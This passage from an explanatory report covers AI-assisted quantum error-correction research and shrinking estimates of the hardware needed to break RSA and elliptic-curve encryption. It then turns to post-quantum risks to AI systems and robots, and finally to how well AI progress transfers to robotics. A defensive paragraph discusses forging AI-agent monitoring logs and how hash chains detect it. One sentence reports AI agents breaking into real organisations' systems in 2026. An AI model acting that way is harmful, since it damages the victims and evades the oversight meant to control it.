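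Ostrovsky reported that the draft did not mention the use of AI. The paper attributes four of the codes and the decoder to an "LLM-assisted heuristic computer search", but only in its appendices. For details, the appendices cite *Atlas of atomic fault-tolerant quantum memory*, a paper in preparation that is probably the follow-up on AI the team promised. It doesn't seem to have appeared yet. Until it does, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from the language model and how much from running a large automated search.

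IBM Research's *Can LLMs discover quantum error correction codes?* describes IBM's own use of the same tool. The model receives a description of a family of codes, some good examples and the properties to improve, and writes programs that generate new codes. A quick test rejects codes with too few logical qubits. A decoder then estimates the distance of the rest, and a slow, exact method checks the best ones. The search found 465 new codes. One holds 50 logical qubits, compared with a previous record of 16 for its family, but its low distance limits its usefulness. IBM says much more work is needed before it can make definite claims about the codes' practical value.

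Liu and Marquardt (2026), in *Large-Language-Model Discovery of Quantum LDPC Codes through Structured Concept Evolution*, tested whether the language model matters by giving different search methods the same number of steps. The best language model beat every run that relied on random changes or simple step-by-step improvement. They also found that searching directly for a low error rate usually worked better than searching for a good ratio of logical qubits and distance to physical qubits. This supports Preskill's point about asking the right question, since a search can only improve the score that people give it.

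*Evolving Decoding Algorithms for Quantum Error Correction* (2026) describes an evolutionary search that produced new decoders without a language model. Simply rewriting and adjusting existing decoders had already made them much faster, though less accurate. Language models are probably useful for this kind of search, but they aren't always necessary.

### What the falling estimates measure

Estimates of the number of qubits needed to break encryption range from tens of millions to 10,000, but they cover two targets, RSA-2048 and ECC-256, and several kinds of hardware. News reports often describe them as a steady fall. RSA-2048 relies on the difficulty of factoring a 2,048-bit number, while ECC-256 uses elliptic curves and 256-bit keys. The two are similarly hard for classical computers to break, but ECC-256 is easier for a quantum computer because its keys are shorter.

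Craig Gidney of Google and a collaborator made the 2019 estimate in the table, and Gidney made the 2025 estimate. Webster and others made the February 2026 estimates. The neutral-atom estimates are from Cain and colleagues, with some running times from Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*. The remaining estimate is Google's, from *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026).

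| Date | Target | Assumed hardware | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | RSA-2048 | Fixed grid, such as superconducting circuits | 20 million | 8 hours |
| 2025 | RSA-2048 | Fixed grid, such as superconducting circuits | Under 1 million | About a week |
| February 2026 | RSA-2048 | 1-microsecond cycle | 98,000 | A month |
| February 2026 | RSA-2048 | 1-millisecond cycle | 1.1 million | A year |
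| March 2026 | RSA-2048 | Neutral atoms | 11,000 | 120 years |
| March 2026 | RSA-2048 | Neutral atoms | 102,000 | 97 days |
| March 2026 | ECC-256 | Superconducting circuits | Under 500,000 | 18 minutes |
| March 2026 | ECC-256 | Neutral atoms | 10,000 | 3 years |
| March 2026 | ECC-256 | Neutral atoms | 12,000 | 264 days |
| March 2026 | ECC-256 | Neutral atoms | 26,000 | 10 days |

A machine with about 10,000 atoms would therefore need more than a century to break a single RSA-2048 key. Cain and colleagues estimate that breaking one in a few months would take about 100,000 atoms, no fewer than the lowest estimate from February. Their improvement is clearer when comparing estimates for equally slow hardware. With a one-millisecond cycle, the number of qubits falls from 1.1 million to 102,000, and the running time also falls.

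Some of the earlier progress also came from using fewer qubits for longer. The machine in the 2025 estimate is much smaller than the one in the 2019 estimate, but it would use about 168 million qubit-hours, compared with 160 million. The smaller size is still valuable because machine size is a major obstacle.

Google's estimate for elliptic curves is nearly 20 times lower than earlier ones. Babbush and colleagues at Google reduced the size of the calculation and found two ways to run it, one with at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other with at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. A Toffoli gate flips one bit if two others are both 1, and takes a lot of resources to run on error-corrected hardware. Cain and colleagues at Caltech and Oratomic used these results in their own estimates and reduced the number of physical qubits needed to run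 the calculation. In their design with about 12,000 atoms, each Toffoli gate takes about 253 cycles of one millisecond, so running 90 million gates in sequence takes 264 days.

Of these estimates, AI is known to have contributed only to the neutral-atom ones, and only to their codes and decoder. Other researchers may have used AI without saying so, and Google has not published its circuits. But Cain and colleagues say the number of qubits needed has fallen by five orders of magnitude in two decades, and language models this capable did not exist for most of that time. Theorists are also still finding denser codes. QuEra, another neutral-atom company, builds on a recent theoretical advance by Kasai and reports codes with just over two physical qubits per logical qubit, though so far it has simulated only storage with them, not computation.

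### Neural networks that decode errors

AI can also work inside a quantum computer, as the decoder that interprets the checks. Suppose one check compares qubits 1 and 2, and another compares qubits 2 and 3. If only the first check fails, qubit 1 has probably flipped. Qubits 2 and 3 might both have flipped instead, but if errors are independent and each has a probability of 0.1%, this is about a thousand times less likely. But on a real chip, a fault might often flip qubits 2 and 3 together, and a decoder that assumes independent errors would then make the wrong correction.

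Belief propagation, a common conventional method, passes estimates between qubits and checks until the estimates converge on a likely error. It can get stuck when several errors explain the check results equally well, and a slower second step is then needed to select one. A neural network instead learns from many examples of errors and their check results. Developers can generate these examples in simulation and add measurements from a real machine, which lets the network learn that machine's typical faults.

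On a code that stores 12 logical qubits in 72 data qubits, one neural-network decoder had a logical error rate almost five times lower than belief propagation with a second step, at a physical error rate of 0.1%. A better decoder saves the most qubits on mediocre hardware, where enlarging the code reduces errors less. On Google's chip, each increase in code size cuts errors by a factor of 2.14. If a new decoder brought the same gain there, it would reduce errors about as much as two increases in size, so a patch of 97 qubits could do almost as well as one of 241. On Helios, where each increase cuts errors by a factor of about 12, the same gain would reduce errors by less than one increase would.

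Decoders must also be fast, as Gu, Bonilla Ataides and colleagues (2026) stress in *Scalable Neural Decoders for Practical Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation*. If a superconducting chip produces results every 1.1 microseconds and the decoder needs 1.2 microseconds to process them, the decoder is a tenth of a second behind after a million rounds. Some gates depend on decoded results, so the quantum computer would have to wait, and its qubits would make more errors while it did. Neutral-atom computers allow nearly a thousand times longer per round, but decoding a block of 5,000 qubits is a much larger problem.

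AI helped to design the decoder that Cain and colleagues used, but the decoder isn't a neural network. It runs five versions of a belief-propagation program, each with slightly different assumptions about the errors, and keeps the most plausible valid answer. People can read and test this program. A neural decoder is harder to inspect, but it can still be tested on errors whose correct interpretation is known.

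### What the hardware still has to do

Jeff Thompson, a Princeton physicist who runs a competing neutral-atom company, told Ostrovsky that many of the team's assumptions are "untested" and that it is "very easy" to shrink a quantum computer on paper by assuming better qubits. Under the paper's own formula, the failure rate of the largest memory code grows at least as fast as the twelfth power of the physical error rate. If that error rate were 0.2% instead of the assumed 0.1%, failures would be about 4,000 times more common, and the calculation would almost certainly fail.

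The fastest designs depend on further assumptions. Breaking ECC-256 in ten days requires running 130 Toffoli gates in parallel, but simulations of the underlying technique have covered only about ten simultaneous measurements. Maria Violaris of Oxford Quantum Circuits told Physics World that the smallest designs mostly combine features that laboratories have demonstrated separately, whereas the faster ones need future innovation. Mikhail Lukin, a founder of QuEra, told Quanta Magazine that the estimates are broadly in line with what his group and others had found, but that the details matter.

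Experiments are advancing quickly but unevenly. A Caltech group has trapped 6,100 atoms in one array but has not used them to compute. A Harvard-led team used 448 atoms in a system that corrected errors below the threshold, according to the University of Maryland's *Developing a Fault Tolerant Quantum Computer* (2025). The system's error rate was about half the threshold, and each cycle took several milliseconds. Google's superconducting Willow chip has 105 qubits, compared with the half a million in the company's estimate.

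Atoms also escape from their traps, so the computer has to replace them during a long calculation. *Quantum error correction with the toric code* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced lost atoms for up to 95 cycles. The researchers added half a second to each cycle, and the stored information outlasted the typical atom, which stayed in its trap for 10 to 16 seconds. This part of the experiment used a repetition code, which protects against only one type of error. Atom Computing's *Quantum Error Correction with Toric Code* describes replacing lost atoms in real time as necessary for continuous operation.

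The following table compares these neutral-atom experiments with what the ten-day attack on ECC-256 would need.

| Requirement | Demonstrated | Needed |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms trapped in one array | 6,100 | 26,000 |
| Atoms in an error-corrected processor | 448 | 26,000 |
| Time per cycle | Several milliseconds | 1 millisecond |
| Consecutive cycles with atom replacement | 95 | 860 million |

The gap in duration is far larger than the gap in size. Mark Saffman, a physicist who also works for a neutral-atom company, told Quanta Magazine that he would like to see a million cycles on 100 or 1,000 qubits first. At a millisecond per cycle, that would take about 17 minutes. Denser codes don't close this gap, and the smallest designs widen it, because a calculation on them would take three years, or about 95 billion cycles.

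Engineers also have to extend precise gates from a few hundred atoms to thousands, which requires more laser power or better use of the lasers they have. They need faster measurements and have to make all these parts work together. AI may help with some of this, for instance by adjusting lasers, but people still have to build each version of the machine, run it and find out why it fails.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a quantum computer takes two years to design and eight to build. If AI makes the design work ten times faster, the project still takes 8.2 years. But if the new design also needs a tenth as many qubits, construction may take much less than eight years. Better error-correcting codes can therefore shorten the project considerably, even if AI does none of the laboratory work.

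This seems to be what changed the Oratomic team's expectations. In November 2025 Dolev Bluvstein, now the company's chief executive, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that many technical challenges remained before anyone could build a computer with millions of qubits. Four months later his team was aiming for tens of thousands. In its launch statement, Oratomic (2026) quoted him as saying that a fault-tolerant machine by the end of the decade is "quite plausible, although not guaranteed". He has a commercial interest in that forecast. The experiments so far don't rule it out, but the number of cycles still required makes it look optimistic.

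In the toy model of linked growth, c, which represents AI's help to quantum computing, is clearly above zero, but nobody can say how large it is. Quantum computing does not yet help AI in return. Huang told Quanta Magazine that once he had a working machine and had tested it with Shor's algorithm, he would try to use it to speed up machine learning. If that succeeded, each technology could begin to speed up the other.

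## Broken encryption and the security of AI systems and robots

AI companies and robot makers depend on public-key cryptography, so a code-breaking quantum computer could harm them even if it were never used to train models or control robots. The damage would depend on which kinds of cryptography fail and on whether the attacker needs the quantum computer during the attack or only years later.

### What would break and what would survive

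Public-key cryptography lets two computers agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can tap. In a toy version of one common method, a robot and its manufacturer's server both use powers of 2 and keep only the remainder after dividing by 11. The robot picks the secret exponent 3 and sends 8, the remainder of 2³. The server picks 6 and sends 9, the remainder of 2⁶. The robot then raises 9 to the power 3, the server raises 8 to the power 6, and both get a remainder of 3, their shared key. An eavesdropper sees the 8 and the 9 but needs one of the secret exponents, called discrete logarithms, to compute the key. Shor's quantum algorithm finds discrete logarithms quickly, even with the huge numbers or elliptic curves used in practice, and it also breaks RSA.

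Digital signatures fail for the same reason. A manufacturer signs software with a private key, and every robot checks the signature with the matching public key. Shor's algorithm calculates the private key from the public one. After that, an attacker can use an ordinary laptop to sign anything in the manufacturer's name.

Symmetric encryption, in which both sides already hold the same secret key, largely withstands quantum computers. The best known quantum attack, Grover's search, would take about 2⁶⁴ steps to find a key among the 2¹²⁸ possible in AES-128, a common cipher. At a millisecond per step, that is about 580 million years. A million quantum computers would still need 580,000 years, because dividing the search among them makes it only a thousand times faster. In *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, a draft NIST plan, Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2024) therefore did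 not expect to replace the institute's symmetric standards, except for a few with unusually short keys.

Most systems use public-key cryptography to agree on a key, then symmetric encryption for everything they send afterwards. An attacker who recorded the start of a connection and has a powerful enough quantum computer can therefore get around symmetric encryption such as AES by calculating the agreed key. A file on a disk is safer if its owner encrypted it with a symmetric key and never sent that key over a vulnerable connection.

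### Stored traffic and forged signatures

An attacker can record encrypted traffic now and read it once a quantum computer can break the encryption, a tactic known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Better encryption can protect future traffic but not what has already been recorded. The attacker would have to choose which recordings to decrypt, because modern protocols create a new key for each connection and each key must be broken separately. The neutral-atom design that needs ten days per elliptic-curve key could decrypt about 36 connections a year, and Google's design, which needs 18 minutes per key, about 29,000.

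A forged signature works only if the attacker has broken the key by the time the robot or server checks the signature. Moody and colleagues point out that a login system stays secure as long as its algorithms are secure when it is used. A company can therefore keep its old signatures until shortly before a code-breaking machine appears, if it knows when that will be and can replace them all in time.

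Forgery could do more harm than data leaks. Cloudflare (2026), which handles a large share of the world's web traffic, says data leaks are severe, "but broken authentication is catastrophic", because an attacker needs only one trusted key to get in. Slow quantum computers are also well suited to this attack. Physics World distinguishes real-time attacks, which need a fast quantum computer, from attacks on archived data, which can take as long as necessary. A public key in use for ten years is much like archived data, since an attacker can spend ten days or even three years breaking it and still have time to use the result. Cloudflare expects the first attackers to target long-lived keys, such as those that sign software. It adds that the owner of a fast machine might prefer to only read traffic, to keep the machine secret.

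### What attackers could do to AI systems and robots

*Google's Threat model for Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schmieg, Kölbl and Endignoux, 2024) explains why the threat to software updates is worst for firmware, the lowest layer of software in a device. When the device starts, a public key built into the chip checks the firmware, which then checks the next layer, and so on up to the applications. The maker usually fixes the first key permanently so that attackers cannot replace it, but then the maker cannot replace it either. Quantum-resistant signatures on the upper layers don't help much if an attacker can forge the firmware beneath them. Moody and colleagues therefore say that devices whose checking code cannot be updated should require quantum-resistant signatures from the start if they may still be in use when quantum computers can forge today's signatures.

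Neither source discusses robots, but extending the warning to them is a small inference, because robots check their software in much the same way as phones and cars do. Cloudflare considers cars and consumer electronics among the hardest products to update, according to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline*. The attacker would also have to deliver the forged software, for instance by impersonating the update server, which becomes easier once the server's signatures can be forged too. Forged software for a phone chatbot might let the attacker steal data, but in a fleet of delivery robots or self-driving cars it could give the attacker control of heavy machines in many cities at once.

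Stolen model weights are a more speculative concern. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per weight, so storing a copy is cheap. But the attacker has to tap a connection that carries the whole model, perhaps between two data centres, and that connection has to use vulnerable encryption. Schmieg and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Google had started to add post-quantum protection to the protocol it uses internally. The weights would also lose value while the attacker waited to decrypt them. Someone who recorded them in 2026 and decrypted them in 2034 would have an eight-year-old model, probably worse than those anyone could download by then. The old weights might still reveal some private training data, or weaknesses that later models share.

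Training data and users' conversations could stay sensitive for much longer. Moody and colleagues say medical records and government secrets need early protection, and National Law Review's *Quantum Readiness Is a Boardroom Issue* adds trade secrets. AI companies handle all of these. A patient who discusses a genetic disease with a chatbot may want it kept secret for life, even after the chatbot is obsolete. People may want the same secrecy for video that a household robot sends from their homes to its maker.

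An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, often logs in to other services with a token, which is a short record of who the agent is and what it may do. If the issuer signs its tokens with a vulnerable key, an attacker could forge tokens for invented agents or give an existing agent more permissions. Schmieg and colleagues describe this weakness for tokens in general, so applying it to AI agents is again an inference. They recommend tokens that the service checks against its own records instead of relying on a signature. Switching to a post-quantum signature can be awkward because a token stored in a browser cookie can be at most 4,096 bytes, and one of the standard signatures takes 4,412 bytes when written as text.

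The risk of tampering with monitoring logs is also inferred, and it is probably the easiest of these problems to prevent. Overseers may rely on a log to find out what an AI agent did. If only a vulnerable signature protects the log, an attacker with access to the file could rewrite it and sign the new version. Overseers can guard against this with a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint and is hardly weakened by quantum computers. Each log entry includes the fingerprint of the previous entry, so changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint. An outside organisation that keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint can then detect the change without relying on a signature.

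### Mosca's rule and a 15-year robot

Organisations can work out when to start replacing their cryptography with a rule named after the cryptographer Michele Mosca. Let X be the number of years for which data must stay secret, Y the number of years the migration will take, and Z the number of years until a code-breaking quantum computer exists. If

X + Y > Z

then it is already too late to protect everything. Data sent just before the end of the migration must stay secret until year X + Y, but the attacker can read it from year Z.

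For a robot whose firmware key is fixed in its chip, the rule needs adjusting so that X is the robot's service life. Suppose X is 15 years and the maker needs three years to design and produce a new chip. The last vulnerable robot then leaves the factory in year 3 and retires in year 18. If the maker can safely replace the key in robots already sold, X is zero and the maker only has to finish before year Z. The following table also covers home recordings that should stay private for 20 years, assuming the maker can protect new recordings within a year. All the inputs are invented.

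| What needs protection | X | Y | X + Y | If the machine arrives in year 9 | If the machine arrives in year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with a fixed key | 15 | 3 | 18 | 9 years too late | 14 years too late |
| Robot with a replaceable key | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 years to spare | 1 year to spare |
| Home recordings | 20 | 1 | 21 | 12 years too late | 17 years too late |

If the maker sells the same number of robots every year, 60% of those in service in year 9 would still have the vulnerable key. If the quantum computer arrived in year 4, the share would be 93%. To have no vulnerable robots left in year 9, a maker doing this calculation at the end of 2026 would have had to change its chips in 2020, nearly four years before NIST published its main post-quantum standards. A long service life is usually an advantage, but here it keeps vulnerable robots in use for longer.

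Nobody knows Z, so the rule cannot give a definite starting date. A 2025 survey that Ostrovsky cites put the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer within a decade at 39%, but a maker whose robots could hurt people might sensibly prepare even if the chance were much smaller. The rule also assumes that a secret keeps its full value for X years and is worthless afterwards. That assumption fits a robot's firmware key better than model weights, which lose value gradually.

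### How the deadlines moved

In early 2024 Schmieg and colleagues placed the main risk ten to 15 years away, or 2034 to 2039. Two years later Google set itself a deadline of 2029. The table lists the main changes since NIST's draft. NIST "deprecates" a method when organisations may still use it at their own risk, and "disallows" it when its standards no longer permit it.

| Date | Organisation | Deadline |
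|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | NIST (draft) | Deprecate vulnerable methods with the shortest keys after 2030 and disallow all vulnerable methods after 2035 |
| March 2026 | Google | Complete its own migration by 2029 |
| April 2026 | Cloudflare | Protect all its products, including signatures, by 2029 |
| June 2026 | White House | Protect key agreement in the most sensitive federal systems by the end of 2030, and signatures by the end of 2031 |
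| October 2026 | NIST (final) | Deprecate all vulnerable methods after 2030 and disallow them after 2035 |

Ivezic (2026) reports in *NIST IR 8547 Final* that the final NIST plan keeps 2035 as the end date but deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030. The draft had applied the 2030 date only to the shortest keys, which include RSA-2048 but not ECC-256. That distinction makes sense against classical attackers, but ECC-256 is easier for a quantum computer to break than RSA-2048.

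Google's *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear* attributes the company's new migration deadline to progress in hardware, error correction and estimates of the resources needed for an attack. Google also gave signatures a higher priority. Cloudflare infers that Google is worried about a code-breaking machine as early as 2030. But a careful company would set an early deadline even if it thought such a machine unlikely, so the deadline isn't a forecast. Both companies also sell security services, and Google is building quantum computers, which gives it unusually good information as well as a commercial interest.

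The earlier federal dates come from the White House's executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). The order also gave regulators until December 2026 to propose a rule requiring certain government contractors to comply with NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030. Such a rule could apply to AI and robotics companies that sell to the government. The federal deadlines do not automatically apply to other private companies, so a maker of household robots may face no such deadline.

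Preparation is uneven. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*, US government auditors reported in October that none of 24 major agencies had fully carried out three basic steps: listing their vulnerable cryptography, estimating costs and testing replacements. Past changes of cryptographic standards have taken ten to 20 years. Encryption of web traffic is much further along, with over 65% of human traffic to Cloudflare protected against later decryption. This excludes automated traffic, including traffic from AI agents. At a briefing for congressional staff on 17 November, a Google analyst repeated the 2029 target and said the time until a code-breaking machine was shrinking, according to MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Federal Agencies to Move Faster on Quantum Defenses*.

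### How much risk this adds

Broken encryption would give attackers a new way into AI systems, but they already have many others. In 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of real organisations without a quantum computer. Someone who wants to steal a model can look for a software bug, trick an employee into revealing a password or bribe an insider. These methods are far cheaper than building a quantum computer, so code-breaking would matter most against targets that are well defended against them. Schmieg and colleagues think governments will probably have the first machines that can break encryption and will try to use them in ways they can deny. This would mainly strengthen governments, which were already the most capable adversaries AI companies faced.

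Forged robot software is the more serious added risk. Its valid signature would pass the usual check, and an automatic update could spread it through a fleet within hours. Recovery would be hard because the channel the maker normally uses to send repairs would no longer be trustworthy. An attacker can cause similar harm today by stealing a signing key or breaking into the maker's build system. A maker can defend against theft by locking the private key in secure hardware, but that gives no protection against someone who calculates the private key from the public key.

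The remedy is already available in three post-quantum standards that NIST published in August 2024, one for agreeing on keys and two for signatures, all of which run on ordinary computers. Regenscheid (2026), a NIST cryptographer, says they perform about as well as current methods but have much larger keys and signatures, which could cause difficulties for links between vehicles. If 100 nearby vehicles each sent ten signed messages a second, 64-byte elliptic-curve signatures would add up to 64 kilobytes a second. Using one of the smaller post-quantum signatures, at 2,420 bytes, would raise the total to about 2.4 megabytes a second.

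Researchers believe that the mathematical problems behind the new methods are hard for quantum computers, but nobody has proved it. Schmieg and colleagues therefore recommend combining most of the new methods with a conventional one, so that an attacker has to break both. For firmware, they prefer a signature scheme whose security depends only on hash functions. Its 7,856-byte signatures are large, but that hardly matters for a firmware file, and a manufacturer that cannot change the scheme for 15 years has good reason to be cautious.

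If the migration succeeds, most of the added risk to AI and robots disappears. Attackers could still decrypt whatever they had recorded beforehand, and might find mistakes in the new software. Organisations also have to disable the old, vulnerable cryptography. Otherwise an attacker can interfere with the start of a connection and make both sides fall back on it (a downgrade attack). Cloudflare adds that organisations must then replace any passwords and access tokens that the old system exposed.

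If the migration is late, the consequences depend on how many keys an attacker can break. A machine that needs ten days per key could break the keys of a few dozen valuable targets a year, possibly including the signing keys of large robot and car makers. Moody and colleagues say that systems will have to stop accepting vulnerable signatures once a code-breaking computer is available. A robot with fixed keys that stops accepting them can no longer receive repairs for ordinary faults, but if it continues, it may accept an attacker's software. In a factory, the owner could put such robots behind a gateway that checks post-quantum signatures and blocks everything else. This is harder for a delivery robot on the street, which has to stay connected over public networks and might be opened by a stranger.

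AI could affect both sides of Mosca's rule. It has already helped with the design of a code-breaking machine, which may reduce Z. It might also reduce Y by helping programmers find and replace old cryptography in large codebases. But it cannot rewrite a key that is fixed in a chip, so the makers of long-lived robots would face the threat sooner and get little help in preparing for it.

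## How far progress in AI carries over to robots

A better general AI model could become part of a robot's software, help engineers train robots, or operate a robot directly. During 2026, general models became much better at working out what a robot should do, but gripping objects, fitting parts together and building affordable machines are still hard.

### Where robots were reliable in early 2026

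Rivière and Denain (2026), writing for the research institute Epoch AI, assessed 14 robot tasks in *Where Autonomy Works*. They counted only autonomous robots, which excludes most industrial robots because those repeat a programmed routine or are steered by a person. By February 2026, robots were in full commercial use for two of the tasks, picking varied items in warehouses and underwater inspection. Delivering food and transporting people around large buildings were at the pilot stage. In the laboratory, robots could sort packages, fold basic laundry and tidy a bedroom fairly reliably. The other seven tasks, including cooking, cleaning a kitchen and assembling IKEA furniture, were further from real use.

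Moving around is easier for robots than handling objects. A robot that drifts ten centimetres off course while crossing a room will usually still arrive, but it will miss a glass if it reaches that far to the left of it.

Robots become less reliable as objects and surroundings become less predictable. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse picking succeeds more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%. The company Physical Intelligence reported success rates of 95% for folding T-shirts and shorts, 75% for harder items such as jeans, and about 52% on average for a set of difficult tasks that included using a key. Google DeepMind's robot laced a shoe in 70% of attempts in an easy version of the task but only 40% in a messy version, although it had learned from more demonstrations. Robots do even worse in homes, failing at about 88% of household tasks according to Stanford's latest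 AI Index, as reported in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026).

Longer tasks are harder because every step is another chance to fail. If the steps are independent and the robot cannot repair mistakes, the chance of finishing is the success rate per step raised to the power of the number of steps.

| Success rate per step | Chance of finishing 10 steps | Chance of finishing 30 steps |
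|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 21% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% |

A robot that notices a dropped towel and picks it up again will do better than this. Cooking is especially hard because its timing means many errors can't be undone.

Rivière and Denain consider transfer the main bottleneck. Engineers usually adjust a robot's model to one task in one setting, so a video of a robot opening a door may show only that it can open that door. Such a robot can work in a warehouse, where the owner can arrange everything around it, but not in a home, where people buy new pans and move the furniture. There are some signs of transfer. Physical Intelligence trained one model on data from about 104 homes, and in new homes it did almost as well as a model trained on those homes. A later model folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. But nobody had tested whether robots could cope with, say, a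 nearly full dishwasher or plates with dried food on them.

Robots are typically three to ten times slower than people. Rivière and Denain think this matters less than transfer because a robot can work 20 hours a day. But in that time, a robot three times slower than a person does less than seven hours of human work, and one ten times slower does two. Slowness matters less in a home because the owner can go out while the robot folds the laundry.

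### What people still do in robot deployments

The number of robots a company owns is a poor measure of how much work they do on their own. Amazon had deployed more than a million robotic units by early 2026, but most had limited autonomy. The following table gives examples from Rivière and Denain's review, all as of February 2026.

| Status | Example | Reported scale | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
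| Commercial, largely autonomous | Mining trucks from Caterpillar and Komatsu | Thousands of vehicles | Remote sites, with minimal human oversight |
| Commercial, largely autonomous | DYNA Robotics' towel folding | Over 200,000 towels in three months | Simple, uniform items |
| Commercial, partly autonomous | Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which unloads boxes | Sold commercially and used in Gap warehouses | An employee has to bring it to the right place |
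| Pilot | Uber Eats delivery robots in Japan | Nearly two years of service | Small areas; wheeled robots occasionally get stuck |
| Pilot, possibly following set routes | WHILL's wheelchairs at Narita Airport | One airport | A fixed, mapped building |
| Partly remote-controlled | Loki Robotics' cleaning robots | Eight-hour shifts for over six months | People took over in many unusual situations |

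DYNA's total comes to about 2,200 towels a day, which one or two people could fold in a shift at 200 an hour each. The result is still better evidence than a short video, because customers accepted 99% of the work. Demonstrations need more caution. For example, 1X has shown its humanoid watering plants, but the robot doesn't appear to have been acting autonomously.

Remote control is a sensible way to start a service, since it keeps customers satisfied and produces recordings for training. But it also lets a fleet grow without any progress in AI, so a better measure of that progress than fleet size is how many hours a robot works for each hour of human help. The robots are doing most of the work if one person can look after 50 of them, but if each robot needs its own person watching, the company still needs as many workers as before, only in a different place.

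### The shortage of robot data

Language models learned from text that people had already written, but nobody had a similar stock of recorded robot movements. Besides the dataset of about a million episodes mentioned earlier, the Stanford Emerging Technology Review lists DROID, which several universities built together. DROID has only 92,000 episodes, covering 86 tasks.

Measured roughly in hours, robot data is much scarcer than text. If a robot episode lasts 30 seconds, a million episodes take about 8,300 hours. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 750 million hours to read the 15 trillion tokens used to train one Llama model. An hour of robot data contains far more numbers than an hour of reading, but many are redundant because consecutive camera images are nearly identical.

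Simulation can provide more data cheaply, but according to the Stanford review, simulators often fail to reproduce the complexity of the real world and favour situations their designers prepared for. Engineers still need extensive real measurements to calibrate them. Friction is a common difficulty. If a simulated cup is slightly less slippery than a real one, a robot may learn a grip that works in the simulator but lets the real cup slip.

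Another source is recordings of people, which the company Generalist AI collects with wearable devices. In November 2025 it announced in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* that it had 270,000 hours of data on handling objects, was adding more than 10,000 hours a week, and considered robotics "no longer limited by data". By April 2026 the total had passed half a million hours, which is consistent with that rate. That is about 60 times as much data as the million episodes in the example, but still tiny compared with 750 million hours.

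### Do robots improve predictably with more data?

Generalist's more important claim is that robot models follow scaling laws, as language models do. A scaling law predicts how much a model improves with more data, computing power or size. For data, the company uses the formula

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

Here L is the error in predicting the next movement on a task, D is the amount of pre-training data, and D_c and α are constants that the company estimates from its experiments. The exponent α determines how much extra data helps. To illustrate with a made-up value, if α were 0.1, ten times as much data would reduce the error by about 21%, and halving the error would take about 1,000 times as much data. Generalist also reports that models with a billion weights stopped benefiting from more data early on, while models with six or seven billion continued to improve.

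Lower prediction error doesn't guarantee that a robot completes its task, because a small error at the moment of contact can matter more than a large one in mid-air. Generalist says that success on real robots also rose with more pre-training data. Its April 2026 announcement of the next model, GEN-1, gives these success rates:

| Task | No pre-training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
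| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The averages are 19%, 64% and 99%. Generalist says that each GEN-1 result required only about an hour of robot data, and that the model folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for earlier systems. The company ran these tests on its own product, and three tasks are a small sample. Continuous runs are more informative than averages, but GEN-1's 86 T-shirts in a row are compatible with a failure rate of about 3%, even if nobody selected the best run. Generalist acknowledges that GEN-1 did not reach 99% on some tasks it tried, and that some uses would need higher success rates. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data either, because GEN-1 also had more computing power, better algorithms and training by trial and error.

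Three papers from 2026 found that robot models improve with more hours of video training data. *EgoScale* (2026) trained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of first-person human video and found that prediction error fell almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of hours. The error also predicted performance on real robots well. *HumanScale* (2026) found a similar but noisier trend between 100 and 5,000 hours, including on tasks the models had not practised. In *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), the success rate on the RoboTwin benchmark rose with the logarithm of the hours of video.

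*EgoScale* reports "no evidence of diminishing returns", which is true only in the sense that each doubling of the data brings the same gain. On a logarithmic trend, going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000 but takes ten times as many extra hours. If a robot succeeded 40% of the time after training on 1,000 hours of data and gained ten percentage points with each tenfold increase, it would need 100 million hours to reach 90%. Cheaper data therefore matters a great deal. *HumanNet* (2026) found that pre-training on 1,000 hours of human video worked about as well as pre-training on 100 hours of robot data, so video would be the better choice if it cost less than a tenth as much per hour.

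None of this shows that progress in language models carries over directly to robots. Generalist trained GEN-1 from scratch on physical data, so a better chatbot would not automatically improve it. The company did borrow the method of pre-training from language models. The Toyota Research Institute tested this method in 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials, and found that a pre-trained model matched or beat specialised ones on nearly all tasks. But an industry can adopt a method only once, so further improvement depends on the industry's own data and computing power, unless the general models themselves become useful to robots.

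### Weak coupling and how it could change

The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (August 2026; full text posted on Substack by ameliakmichael) argued that AI and robotics were only weakly coupled. It explains that many robot models contain a small vision-language model, which interprets the instruction and identifies objects. Physical Intelligence's π0 used one with three billion weights, and the robot company Figure used one with seven billion. These models can already find a cup on a table, so replacing them with one that can also prove theorems would not make the robot any better at picking the cup up.

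*VLM4VLA* (2026) tested this kind of transfer more directly by building robot models on nine open vision-language models. The models performed inconsistently across robot tasks, so a developer could not choose the best general model and expect the best robot.

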